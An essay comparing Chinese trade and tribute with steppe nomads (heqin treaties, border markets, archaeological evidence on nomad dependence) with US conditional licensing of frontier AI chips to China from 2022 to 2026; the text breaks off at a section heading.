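# Chinese Trade and Tribute with Steppe Nomads as a Precedent for Conditional Access to Frontier AI Chips

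## The two cases and the argument that connects them

From the second century BCE to the seventeenth century CE, Chinese states supplied grain, silk and other goods to northern steppe peoples, and Chinese officials repeatedly tried to use that supply to keep the border peaceful. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and since August 2025 it has granted some of those licences on stated terms. One possible reason to grant them is conditional access, meaning supply that continues only while the buyer meets certain conditions. The steppe trade looks like a long trial of that idea. In this comparison, the United States and its allies are the supplier, as imperial China was, and modern China is the buyer, as the nomads were.

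### The northern peoples and their trade

The Xiongnu were a confederation of herding tribes who united in 209 BCE under a supreme ruler, the chanyu. The Han dynasty, founded three years later, traded and fought with them for most of its existence. The Qin dynasty, which preceded the Han, had seized large areas of grazing land, and the historian Jonathan Markley, in *China versus the Barbarians* (2021), thinks this threat probably drove the scattered tribes to join together.

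Three later peoples also matter. The Khitan founded the Liao dynasty in the tenth century and governed Chinese farming districts as well as their own herders. Under a treaty of 1005, the Song dynasty to the south paid them silver and silk every year. The Jurchen of Manchuria, who farmed, hunted and kept herds, destroyed the Liao in 1125 and ruled northern China as the Jin dynasty. Their descendants, the Manchus, conquered the whole country in the seventeenth century. The Mongols, whom Genghis Khan united in 1206, ended the Jin, ruled China as the Yuan dynasty until 1368, and then faced the Ming dynasty across the northern frontier. The case for dependence is easier to make for the Xiongnu and the Ming-period Mongols, who had to get most farm goods from outside, than for the Liao and Jin, whose courts could tax Chinese farmers of their own.

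Herding suited the dry steppe, where crops often failed. The herds provided milk, meat, wool, skins and transport, but were threatened by disease, predators and weather, according to Shippensburg University's lecture outline *Qin Dynasty-Han Dynasty Northern Frontier 215 BCE to 54 BCE*. The northern peoples mainly sold horses, along with sheep, cattle, hides and furs, and the Jurchen also sold ginseng and pearls. Their rulers could also offer to hold back their riders, which the Chinese court wanted. China could offer grain, silk, plainer cloth, alcohol and, in later centuries, tea. It also supplied some ironware, though officials often tried to keep iron from crossing the border. Archaeologists have found silk in Xiongnu graves at Noin Ula in Mongolia.

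### Heqin, tribute missions and border markets

Goods moved north through three channels. The first was heqin, usually translated as "peace and kinship", a treaty under which the Han court paid the Xiongnu for peace. In 200 BCE Xiongnu forces surrounded the first Han emperor, Liu Bang, near Pingcheng and forced him to negotiate. According to Shippensburg University, the treaty of 198 BCE had four terms: yearly payments to the Xiongnu, a Han princess as a wife for the chanyu (the Xiongnu ruler), equal rank for the two states, and the Great Wall as the boundary between them. The payments included silk, alcohol and grain. According to Markley, the court hoped that the princess would bear a son who would become chanyu and owe allegiance to China, but this never happened. The two sides renewed the treaty more than once, the last time in 135 BCE, two years before the Han court tried to trap the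 chanyu at the city of Mayi.

A tribute mission was an embassy that brought gifts to the Chinese court, acknowledged its rank and took home gifts, often of greater value. The southern Xiongnu accepted this kind of relationship in 54 BCE. They sent a prince to the Han court as a hostage, paid homage to the emperor and presented tribute, and the emperor gave them gifts in return. They also gained more trade and an alliance against the northern Xiongnu, although neither was a formal term of the agreement. The southern Xiongnu had by then lost pasture to Han armies and fought a civil war over the succession, so their submission is weak evidence that Chinese goods alone could persuade nomads to submit. Historians also use the word "tribute" for the payments that the Han made to the Xiongnu under heqin.

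Border markets were held at licensed places and times, and officials could open, limit or close them. Herders and merchants traded there for themselves, without waiting for a ruler to share out what he had received through a treaty or an embassy. The markets could also survive the collapse of a treaty. In 129 BCE, four years after the failed ambush at Mayi, the Han sent four columns of 10,000 cavalry each to catch the Xiongnu near the border markets, which suggests that the Xiongnu were still using them.

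The channels gave the Chinese court different kinds of control. Heqin was close to all or nothing, since stopping the payments broke the treaty. With tribute missions, the court could vary how often embassies came, how many people they brought and how generous the return gifts were, and it could favour one chief over a rival. Border markets were the closest historical equivalent of an export licence, because officials could close a market for a season or ban a single product, such as iron, while other trade continued.

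### A record written by the supplier

Most steppe peoples of the Han period left no writing, and nearly everything known about what they wanted comes from Chinese officials and court historians. The Khitan, Jurchen and Mongols later had their own scripts, but Chinese writers still produced most of the surviving accounts of frontier trade.

The bias in Chinese records affects both their vocabulary and their account of who was to blame. A court that thought of itself as the centre of the world had reason to record a payment as a gift and a trading party's visit as an act of submission. Chinese texts also give us both sides of a dispute over a large raid led by a Xiongnu noble in 177 BCE. The chanyu said that he had not known of the attack and that Chinese officials had provoked it by insulting the noble and encroaching on his land. Emperor Wen replied that "those who break off relations are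 always on the Xiongnu side".

The writers also had policies to defend. The main source for the early period is the *Shiji*, a history by Sima Qian (about 145 to 86 BCE), who opposed Emperor Wu's war against the Xiongnu. Markley notes that Sima Qian took pains to stress the losses in the campaign of 119 BCE, including a claimed 110,000 horses. The *Shiji* describes the fight at Pingcheng in nine chapters, and the versions conflict so badly that nobody can say with confidence what happened.

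The Kul Tigin inscriptions, which Turkic rulers had carved on stone pillars in Mongolia in the eighth century CE, are a rare account from the steppe side. In one passage, a ruler warns the Turks that the Chinese had used sweet words and soft silk to lure many of their people close and then to their deaths. This is good evidence that at least one northern ruler saw Chinese goods as a danger. But it is also political speech from a ruler with his own reasons to keep followers away from China, and it dates from some nine hundred years after the first heqin treaty.

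Officials' motives make it harder to judge whether trade kept the peace. Those who had argued for opening a market had every reason to credit it with a quiet year, while those who wanted war had every reason to call the same market a failure. The modern record also comes mostly from the supplier's side, since most documents describing chip licensing are American rules, reports to Congress and advice from American law firms to their clients.

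### Compute, frontier chips and export licences

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a model by repeating calculations over a large body of data. Running the finished model takes more calculation for every answer. Both require chips that perform many calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Frontier chips are the most powerful chips sold for this work. The American company Nvidia designs the best known ones, and its competitor AMD sells similar ones. Firms in Taiwan manufacture most of these chips.

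US rules grade chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules also use memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, which matters a good deal for running large models.

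An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer, often with conditions attached. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant one. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the law also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and a further rule covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. BIS almost always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial", a policy some lawyers describe as an effective ban. Under "case-by-case review", an applicant who meets the criteria has a real chance of approval.

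A buyer can also get remote access, which means renting time on chips in a data centre elsewhere instead of importing them.

### US chip licensing for China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia then adapted its chips as BIS tightened the rules. The first controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company made slower versions, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which again fell below the limits. The United States also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chip-making equipment with its own, so the supplier in the modern case is the United States together with its allies.

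In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, with no end date. This is often called a ban, and it worked as one. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, 2025). In July the administration said that it would allow the sales, and in August BIS approved them on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

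In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. American law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore set up the payment as an import tariff, due when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service considers the arrangement's legality debatable.

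The licensing terms came in January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which does not mention the 25%. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies; Nvidia's newer B200 is too powerful. An exporter who wants this treatment must meet a long list of conditions, among them:

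- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the deal, tests samples from every shipment on American soil.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau stays at or below 50% of what American customers have received of the same product since it went on sale.
- The exports do not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.
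- The chips do not go to military or intelligence users, who may not have remote access to them either.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places.

The volume cap limits Chinese buyers to a third of the combined American and Chinese supply of a given chip. BIS expected the change to add about a hundred licence applications a year.

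BIS then approved exports of far fewer chips than applicants had requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives figures that a House committee released in November. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested in the same 21 applications. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These approvals permitted sales, but Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China even though it held approvals.

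On 31 May of the same year, BIS issued guidance confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing capacity, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology firms.

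BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule exempts the kind of commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on.

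The requirement for new shipments applied at once. The grace period described in some accounts, which lasts 90 days and ends on 17 February 2027, covers only data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale before the rule came out. By then they must have a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A separate clause gives 30 days to certain shipments that were already on their way.

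### The argument in five premises

The claim that the frontier trade is a precedent for chip policy is not an established doctrine. It combines work by historians of China's frontier and analysts of export controls, who were mostly answering other questions. Some ideas do appear in discussions of both. The strategist Edward Luttwak has read Han policy as the deliberate creation of dependence, and in 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. An argument from one case to the other needs more than shared ideas, because it also has to state its assumptions.

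| Role | Northern frontier | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The Chinese court and its frontier officials | The US government and its allies |
| Buyer | Xiongnu, Khitan, Mongol and Jurchen rulers and their followers | Chinese technology firms and the Chinese government |
| Goods | Grain, silk, cloth, some ironware | Frontier chips, and remote access to them |
| Means of control | Heqin payments, tribute missions, border markets | Export licences |
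| Conduct the supplier wants | No raids, respect for the court's rank | No military use, no unapproved resale or rental |
| What the buyer can withhold or do | Horses, raids | Rare earths, access to the Chinese market |

Four terms describe the relations between these parties. Dependence is how much a buyer would lose if supply stopped, after it had turned to the best substitute. Substitution is the act of turning to one, whether through home production, another supplier or a different way of working. Leverage is the ability to change a buyer's conduct by threatening to stop supply, and counter-leverage is whatever the buyer can withhold or do in return. The argument then runs:

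1. The buyer depends on the goods.
2. The supplier can withhold them at a cost it can bear.
3. The supplier ties supply to conduct that it can see.
4. Supply on these terms changed buyers' conduct in the past.
5. Frontier chips resemble the old goods in these respects.

Therefore, conditional access to chips can change a buyer's conduct.

For the nomads, the first premise usually rests on the trade-or-raid thesis, the view that they needed goods from farming societies and took them by force when they could not trade for them. Markley rejects this thesis for the Xiongnu, so even the first premise is in dispute. The fourth premise provides the historical precedent. Without it, the others might still make a reasonable theory of how chip controls could work. The fifth can be false even if the fourth is true, because silk and grain might have influenced the steppe through properties that chips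 lack. The conclusion is only that conditional access can change conduct, which could mean military use or, as some proposals have it, safety practices in AI development.

A little algebra shows how the first three premises depend on each other. Let D be the buyer's dependence, and C what it would cost the buyer to behave as the supplier asks. Let p be the chance, as the buyer sees it, that supply stops after a breach, and q the chance that supply stops even though the buyer has complied. Compliance pays only when

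(p − q) × D > C.

The first premise makes D large. The second keeps p high, because a supplier that can't do without the sales cannot credibly threaten to stop them. The third maintains the gap between p and q. If the supplier cannot see what the buyer does, good and bad conduct lead to much the same result, and the left side shrinks towards zero however dependent the buyer is.

It also shrinks if the supplier changes its terms for reasons of its own. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the American limits, but the licence requirement of April 2025 stopped its sale anyway. Sales were allowed again three months later, while Washington and Beijing were bargaining over tariffs. A Chinese firm that watched this had reason to estimate q as fairly high. The Xiongnu had reason to do the same after 133 BCE. The Han court had renewed its treaty with them two years earlier, but that year it hid several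 hundred thousand soldiers around Mayi and sent an agent to lure the chanyu there.

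## What the nomads needed from China

Conditional access can only work on a buyer who depends on the goods, and historians have disagreed for decades over whether the nomads did. The question is hard to settle partly because nomads' needs differed. A herding family at the end of a bad winter, a chanyu with two dozen commanders to keep loyal, and a smith making arrowheads might all have wanted something from China, but a closed border would have hurt each of them differently.

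### Three kinds of dependence

Subsistence dependence is a people's need to get food and other necessities, above all grain, from outsiders. If herders could not survive an ordinary year on their animals and own crops, a supplier who stopped selling grain could starve them.

Political dependence is a ruler's need for goods to give away. By passing silk, alcohol and lacquerware on to lesser chiefs, a chanyu gave them a reason to stay in the confederation. Without such gifts, the chiefs might leave even if everyone had enough to eat.

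Military dependence is the need for materials of war, mainly iron and finished weapons.

Some goods had more than one use. A chief could eat the grain that the Han court sent or give it away as a favour, and a smith could turn an iron pot into arrowheads. But food, gifts and weapons have different substitutes, so even if the Xiongnu could feed themselves, their ruler may still have needed silk for gifts.

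The economist Albert Hirschman, writing with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind, argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over another from its ability to interrupt their trade. He measured the other country's dependence by how much it would lose and how hard it would find it to adjust. The volume of trade is a poor guide to dependence, because a country may buy a lot of something it could easily make at home and very little of something it cannot replace.

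Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give a modern version of the idea. They imagine a country that combines many inputs to produce what it consumes, and a powerful supplier that cuts some of them off. The country's loss is

β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the threatened goods, and σ measures how easily the country can use other goods instead. β lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how strongly output responds to inputs. The formula applies when σ is above 1, because at 1 or below, the inputs are so hard to replace that losing any one of them stops production.

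Suppose β is close to 1. A buyer who spends 5% of its income on a good that is hard to replace (σ = 1.2) loses about 23% of its consumption when supply stops. A buyer who spends 40% on a good with ready substitutes (σ = 5) loses about 12%, so the smaller trade creates roughly twice the dependence. Nobody can estimate σ for the Xiongnu, but the formula shows that their dependence on China was determined by what they could have used instead, as well as by how much cloth and grain crossed the border.

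### The trade-or-raid thesis and its critics

The trade-or-raid thesis is mainly about subsistence. Herds provide no grain or metal, and one hard winter can kill most of a family's animals. Chinese farmers had what the herders lacked and, except for horses, had less need for what the herders sold. On this view, the nomads always wanted trade more than China did, and closing the markets led to raids.

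The anthropologist Anatoly Khazanov gave the thesis its broadest form in *Nomads and the Outside World* (1984). In a passage quoted in *Environmental history of the Xiongnu* (2018), he wrote that "nomads could never exist on their own without the outside world". *Peace, War, and Trade Along the Great Wall* (Jagchid and Symons, 1989) applied a similar idea to China's frontier and treated trade as the main factor in whether there was peace or war there for two thousand years. Some Chinese officials had held this view too, including Feng Feng-shih, who told the Ming court in 1577 that "when there are markets and tribute, there is no war". Feng knew the frontier question well, but he was arguing over policy, so his remark is better evidence of what some officials believed than of why Mongols raided.

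Raids had other causes too. The Korean article *16세기 몽골의 위태로운 경계로서의 만리장성* (roughly, "The Great Wall as Mongolia's precarious border in the sixteenth century") argues that many Mongol raids were retaliation against Ming generals and their retainers, who had been riding north to seize animals because horses, cattle, meat, wool and hides sold well in China. If so, the Chinese also needed goods from the steppe, and a raid alone does not show that the raiders were short of grain. But the article covers only one century, and raiders could have been retaliating and short of grain at the same time.

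The historian Nicola Di Cosmo made the most damaging objection in *Ancient Inner Asian Nomads* (1994). He argued that scholars had based their idea of the pure nomad, who owns nothing but animals, on Chinese stereotypes and modern herders, then projected it onto the ancient steppe. According to Di Cosmo, the peoples of the Xiongnu confederation included farmers and metalworkers, and China was only one of their trading partners. The Xiongnu also taxed the oasis cities of the Tarim Basin, in present-day Xinjiang, through an official titled Commandant over Slaves.

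Di Cosmo's objection affects both parts of Hirschman's measure. Steppe farming and metalworking would make Chinese goods easier to replace, and income from the oases would reduce China's share of what the Xiongnu got from outside. Archaeologists can check much of this.

### Millet in the bones

Archaeologists can learn about ancient diets from the carbon in bones and teeth. Millet is a C4 plant, which means it takes in carbon dioxide by a different chemical route from C3 plants such as wheat, barley and most of the grasses of the northern steppe. C4 plants contain relatively more carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, and so do the people and animals that eat them. Laboratories report the result as a negative number, in parts per thousand relative to a standard, and a less negative number means more food from C4 plants. Collagen, the protein in bone, mostly reflects the protein a person ate,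 while tooth enamel reflects the whole diet during the childhood years when the tooth formed.

*Economic Diversification Supported the Growth of Mongolia's Nomadic Empires* (Wilkin, Ventresca Miller and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 137 people from 60 sites across Mongolia, who lived between about 4400 BCE and 1300 CE. The study compared 80 collagen samples and 108 enamel samples with published values for animals from the region, to avoid mistaking a change in local vegetation for a change in human diet. It also estimated how many of each person's calories came from C4 plants.

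Before 800 BCE, the estimates range from about 2.5% to 5% of calories, which wild plants and grazing animals could account for. In the later periods combined, regional averages in Mongolia range from 3% to 26%. The highest are in north-central Mongolia, where few wild C4 plants would have grown. Wilkin and colleagues conclude that many people in the Xiongnu and Mongol empires ate substantial amounts of millet. A few others had values that suggest they ate wheat or barley instead.

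The enamel averages show where this conclusion is strong and where it is thin:

| Period | Wetter steppe (samples) | Dry zone (samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 800 BCE | −14.1 (3) | −13.0 (4) |
| Early Iron Age, 800–200 BCE | −11.1 (15) | none |
| Xiongnu, 200 BCE–250 CE | −10.7 (29) | −12.3 (4) |
| Mongol, 1200–1375 CE | −10.6 (5) | −11.7 (5) |

The shift on the wetter steppe is large, but it is measured against only three early teeth. The Early Iron Age figures come from one cemetery, at Chandman Mountain in the far north-west. That area had close ties to the Minusinsk Basin in southern Siberia, where people were already eating millet, so the date of 800 BCE may not hold for the rest of Mongolia. After the Early Iron Age the average hardly changes, but the differences between individuals grow, with some Xiongnu eating almost no C4 food and others eating a lot. Most of the samples from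 the imperial periods came from elite tombs, so they are weak evidence about the food supply of ordinary herders, which is what the trade-or-raid thesis concerns.

*Intensification in pastoralist cereal use coincides with the expansion of trans-regional networks* (Ventresca Miller and Makarewicz, 2019), an earlier comparison of the whole Eurasian steppe, puts the change in Mongolia later. It uses published carbon and nitrogen isotope values for people and livestock from 78 sites. Where people live off their animals, the two values should rise and fall together in humans as they do in the herds. Regular grain-eating breaks this pattern. In Mongolia the pattern broke only towards the end of the first millennium BCE, about when the Xiongnu confederation formed, and people there ate less grain than in any other Iron Age steppe region. Herders across the steppe ate less millet than Chinese farmers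 of the same period.

Makarewicz, Winter-Schuh and colleagues (2024), in *Local circulation of elites punctuated by transregional mobility enabled steppe political consolidation*, were more cautious still. They tested teeth from 15 members of the Xiongnu middle elite at Baga Gazaryn Chuluu, a granite outcrop in the Gobi Desert. One person's first molar suggested a childhood diet heavy in C4 plants, a group that includes millet. Almost all the other values could have come from eating the meat and milk of local sheep, which graze on wild C4 plants. Adults at the site may also have eaten millet without giving it to children, which would not show up in enamel formed during childhood.

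The Gobi results do not overturn those from the north, because desert vegetation makes millet hard to detect, and in Wilkin and colleagues' data the dry zone shows a much smaller change than the wetter steppe. A fair reading of all three studies is that some Xiongnu ate millet regularly, mostly in the north, and many others ate little or none.

### Who grew the grain

This evidence does not show where the millet came from, because millet grown in northern Mongolia leaves the same carbon signature in teeth as millet grown in the Yellow River valley. The timing does not help much either, because consumption rose as the Xiongnu state took shape, and the new state could have organised farming or become strong enough to obtain Chinese grain. Makarewicz and colleagues write that how much of the millet was grown locally, moved around the steppe or imported from China "is unknown".

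Wilkin and colleagues argue for local farming from evidence other than the isotopes. Excavators have found tools for ploughing, hoeing and grinding at permanent Xiongnu settlements in Mongolia, and charred millet, barley and wheat at the pit-house villages of Boroo. Some of the Boroo grain was still in its husk, and Wilkin and colleagues think nobody would have carried it far in that state. At Ivolga, a large Xiongnu settlement south of Lake Baikal, excavators found ploughshares along with wheat and barley, which take longer to ripen than millet and need more labour. Chinese accounts of the first century CE also mention a Xiongnu official called the Lord of Millet Distribution.

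The ploughshares are the best of this evidence of farming, because people who only imported grain would not have needed them. The husks are less convincing, since a supplier might have sent grain in the husk so that it would keep longer. The official's title could equally describe someone who distributed Chinese millet or someone who ran farms. Some of the farmers may have been Chinese captives or deserters, but the Han court still had no control over a harvest near Lake Baikal.

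The size of the treaty payments also counts against the idea that they fed a whole people. The *Hanshu*, the official history of the first half of the Han dynasty, records a letter of 89 BCE in which the chanyu demanded 10,000 measures of alcohol, 5,000 *hu* of millet and 10,000 pieces of silk a year. A *hu* was about 20 litres, so the millet would have weighed some 75 to 80 tonnes. That would feed about 350 people for a year at 600 grams a day each, or about 1,400 if millet made up a quarter of their diet. Both numbers are tiny for a confederation whose army had once surrounded a Han emperor. The letter was also only an opening demand, which the Han court did not accept. Herders could buy more grain at the border markets, but nobody recorded how much.

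Averages may hide the times when grain mattered most. Wilkin and colleagues suggest that crops protected the steppe empires against the loss of livestock in harsh winters. A family that ate little grain in a good year might have had nothing else to eat after its herd froze. The *Hanshu* describes a disaster of this kind in the winter of 72 to 71 BCE, when deep snow caught a Xiongnu army on its way home. Enemies then attacked from three sides, and the history claims that famine killed three in ten of the people and half of the animals. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, σ falls sharply in such a year because the animals that usually substitute for grain have died.

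This is the most defensible version of subsistence dependence. Under it, the Han court's threat to withhold grain would have been strong only in years that no official could predict. Even then, the court would have had little to withhold if it had let the trade lapse in good years.

### Silk and the ruler's following

In *The Perilous Frontier* (1989) and other works, the anthropologist Thomas Barfield accepted that ordinary nomads could usually feed themselves, but argued that the Xiongnu empire depended on Chinese goods. Its ruler, the chanyu, could not tax scattered herders heavily, because they had little to spare and could move away. Instead, he used raids and treaties to extract silk, alcohol and grain from the Han. He shared these goods among the chiefs below him, who gained more from belonging to the confederation than from leaving it. Barfield called such states "shadow empires"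 because they grew up beside a rich and united China and drew on its wealth. Without that wealth, he argued, they would break up into tribes.

The list in the letter of 89 BCE fits this explanation better than a food shortage. The *Shiji* lists twenty-four great commanders under the chanyu. If he had divided 10,000 pieces of silk equally among them, each would have received more than 400, enough to clothe a household and reward many followers. The demand for alcohol also makes more sense for a court that held feasts than for a people short of food.

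Graves provide independent evidence that local leaders used foreign luxuries to mark their position. Makarewicz and colleagues describe middle-elite burials, which lie under rings of stone across Mongolia and southern Siberia. Many contain Chinese lacquer bowls and bronze mirrors. Larger and more elaborate graves tend to hold richer foreign goods, and the pattern is similar enough across Xiongnu territory that Makarewicz and colleagues infer formal rules about what people of each rank could own.

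The same graves also contain glass and stone beads from Central Asia, worked gold and silver, and coffins of larch hauled to the Gobi from the northern forests. Chinese goods were one source of prestige among several. Livestock was another, and the number of sacrificed animals varies between graves. Makarewicz and colleagues also think that leaders built support without needing Chinese permission, by travelling among neighbouring groups, giving gifts and arranging marriages.

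Barfield's critics add that steppe hierarchies were older than any Chinese empire. Between about 1400 and 700 BCE, Late Bronze Age herders in northern Mongolia built large monuments and had modest differences of rank while living off their own animals. This is a good objection to the claim that nomads learned to form states from China, but a weaker one to the claim that a confederation stretching thousands of kilometres needed outside income to hold together, because the Bronze Age groups were far smaller.

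The dates of the heqin treaties offer a rough test of whether the Xiongnu confederation depended on Chinese payments. The Xiongnu united in 209 BCE, eleven years before the first treaty, so Han payments cannot explain how the confederation began. The last treaty collapsed in 133 BCE, but the confederation survived for about another seventy-five years before it split in a war over the succession. If the payments had been all that held the chiefs together, it should have split much sooner. However, the Xiongnu still got Chinese goods after 133 BCE through raids and, for part of this period, border markets.

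The chanyu also taxed the oasis cities. Around 60 BCE the Xiongnu prince in charge of them defected to the Han, who appointed their own official to oversee the cities, and the post of Commandant over Slaves ended. The civil war followed within a few years. By then the Xiongnu had also lost pasture, animals and battles, and nobody can say how much the lost taxes contributed. But the sequence fits a version of Barfield's theory in which the state needed revenue from outside the steppe, and China was the largest source but not the only one.

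Di Cosmo's later *State Formation and Periodization in Inner Asian History* (1999) comes close to this position. It divides the history of the steppe empires into four periods according to how well they could extract outside wealth to maintain their governments and armies. The Xiongnu belong to the first, when empires relied on tribute. Later empires added trade, then governed farmland alongside the steppe, as the Liao did, and finally taxed their farming subjects directly. Di Cosmo and Barfield therefore agree that a large steppe state could not live on its herds alone. They disagree about how much of the missing income had to come from China, and about how much of their state's structure the Xiongnu had developed themselves. The first disagreement is the one that matters for judging Chinese leverage, because the Chinese court could withhold only the income it supplied.

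### Iron and weapons

The case for military dependence is the weakest for the Xiongnu. Their main strength was the mounted archer, and the steppe provided nearly everything he used. Its horses were better and more numerous than China's, and bowyers made the bows from wood, horn and sinew. The Xiongnu used iron for arrowheads, blades and riding gear, though some arrowheads could be made of bone instead. Grave finds show that they had plenty of iron objects. A burial at Baga Gazaryn Chuluu contained iron arrowheads, and other ring graves held iron weapons, but these objects could have come from either side of the border.

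Furnaces are better evidence because they show where the iron was made. At Khustyn Bulag, in the Kherlen valley of central Mongolia, a Mongolian and Japanese team excavated furnaces in which people of the Xiongnu period had smelted iron from ore. They were bloomery furnaces, which produce a spongy lump of iron that a smith then hammers into shape. Han ironworks relied mainly on much larger blast furnaces, which melted the metal so that workers could cast it in moulds. The steppe smelters were therefore not simply copying Chinese foundries on a smaller scale.

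A few furnaces are not enough evidence to tell how much of their iron the Xiongnu made themselves. They may still have wanted Chinese cast iron, which was cheap and came in shapes that were hard to forge, such as cooking pots. Chinese officials repeatedly banned iron exports, which suggests they thought nomads would gain from having more iron. But the bans don't show that nomads needed Chinese iron to fight, since a ban could have raised the price of arrowheads without reducing the number of mounted archers.

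The nomads' need for Chinese iron probably changed over time. We can infer little about the Mongols of the sixteenth century from what the Xiongnu could smelt in the first century BCE. The Mongols had their own smiths but also pressed the Ming for iron pots.

### What this means for the first premise

Political dependence has the best support. It fits the goods the chanyu asked for, the luxuries in the graves, and the agreement between Barfield and Di Cosmo on the need for outside wealth. Subsistence dependence is plausible for bad years and for some groups, but the archaeological record does not show that the Xiongnu as a whole relied on Chinese grain. For the Xiongnu, the premise that "the buyer depends on the goods" should therefore be narrowed to the ruler's dependence on income from outside the steppe, a large but varying part of which came from China.

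If the nomads needed China for luxuries that marked rank, the frontier offers weaker support for a general theory of conditional access, because such luxuries are easier to replace than food in a famine. A chief could also reward his men with gold, captives, cattle or Central Asian cloth. For a threat to withhold goods to be effective, the Han court had to control the alternatives as well as its own exports, and it gained that control in the Tarim Basin only after decades of war.

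Stopping the silk would also have weakened the chanyu, whom the court wanted to restrain his riders. His authority over the chiefs came partly from the gifts he gave them, so he would have had a strong reason to comply but less power to make others do so. A chief who no longer received his share could raid on his own account, and the chanyu might be unable to stop him. A chanyu did submit in person at the Han court in 51 BCE, but only after the confederation had split in two, and he could speak only for the southern half.

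## What a buyer of frontier chips depends on

The Xiongnu had substitutes for at least some Chinese goods. Likewise, a Chinese AI developer that lost its supply of American chips could buy from Huawei, rent Nvidia chips in other countries or look for smuggled ones. Analysts can count chips and photograph data centres from space, so they can estimate what the developer would still lose better than historians can estimate the chanyu's need for silk. But much of the evidence concerns trade that the parties have reason to hide.

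### The chip and its nearest substitute

Huawei has the largest market share of any Chinese designer of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's B300. On 4-bit numbers, which developers often use to run finished models, the B300 can perform 13,500 trillion operations a second and the Ascend 2,000 trillion. On 8-bit numbers, the Ascend performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

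A buyer could make up for slower chips by using more of them. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the Ascend with faster memory and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as the Ascend, but both offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip could therefore be nearly as good a buy for the part of running a model that consists mostly of repeatedly reading its numbers from memory. Huawei also links far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in a product due in late 2026, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Chips at opposite ends of such a system exchange data more slowly than neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

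The shortage of Huawei chips is harder to work around. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of calculation, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds the gap to 25 times.

That comparison exaggerates China's loss, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies would have bought only part of its output. The licence figures are a better guide. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips that BIS had approved for export by May 2026 had roughly as much total computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give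 China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

A company that lost its Nvidia supply could not simply order more chips from Huawei. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home. If every Chinese developer turned to Huawei at once, they would mostly be bidding against each other for the same chips.

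### The software written for it

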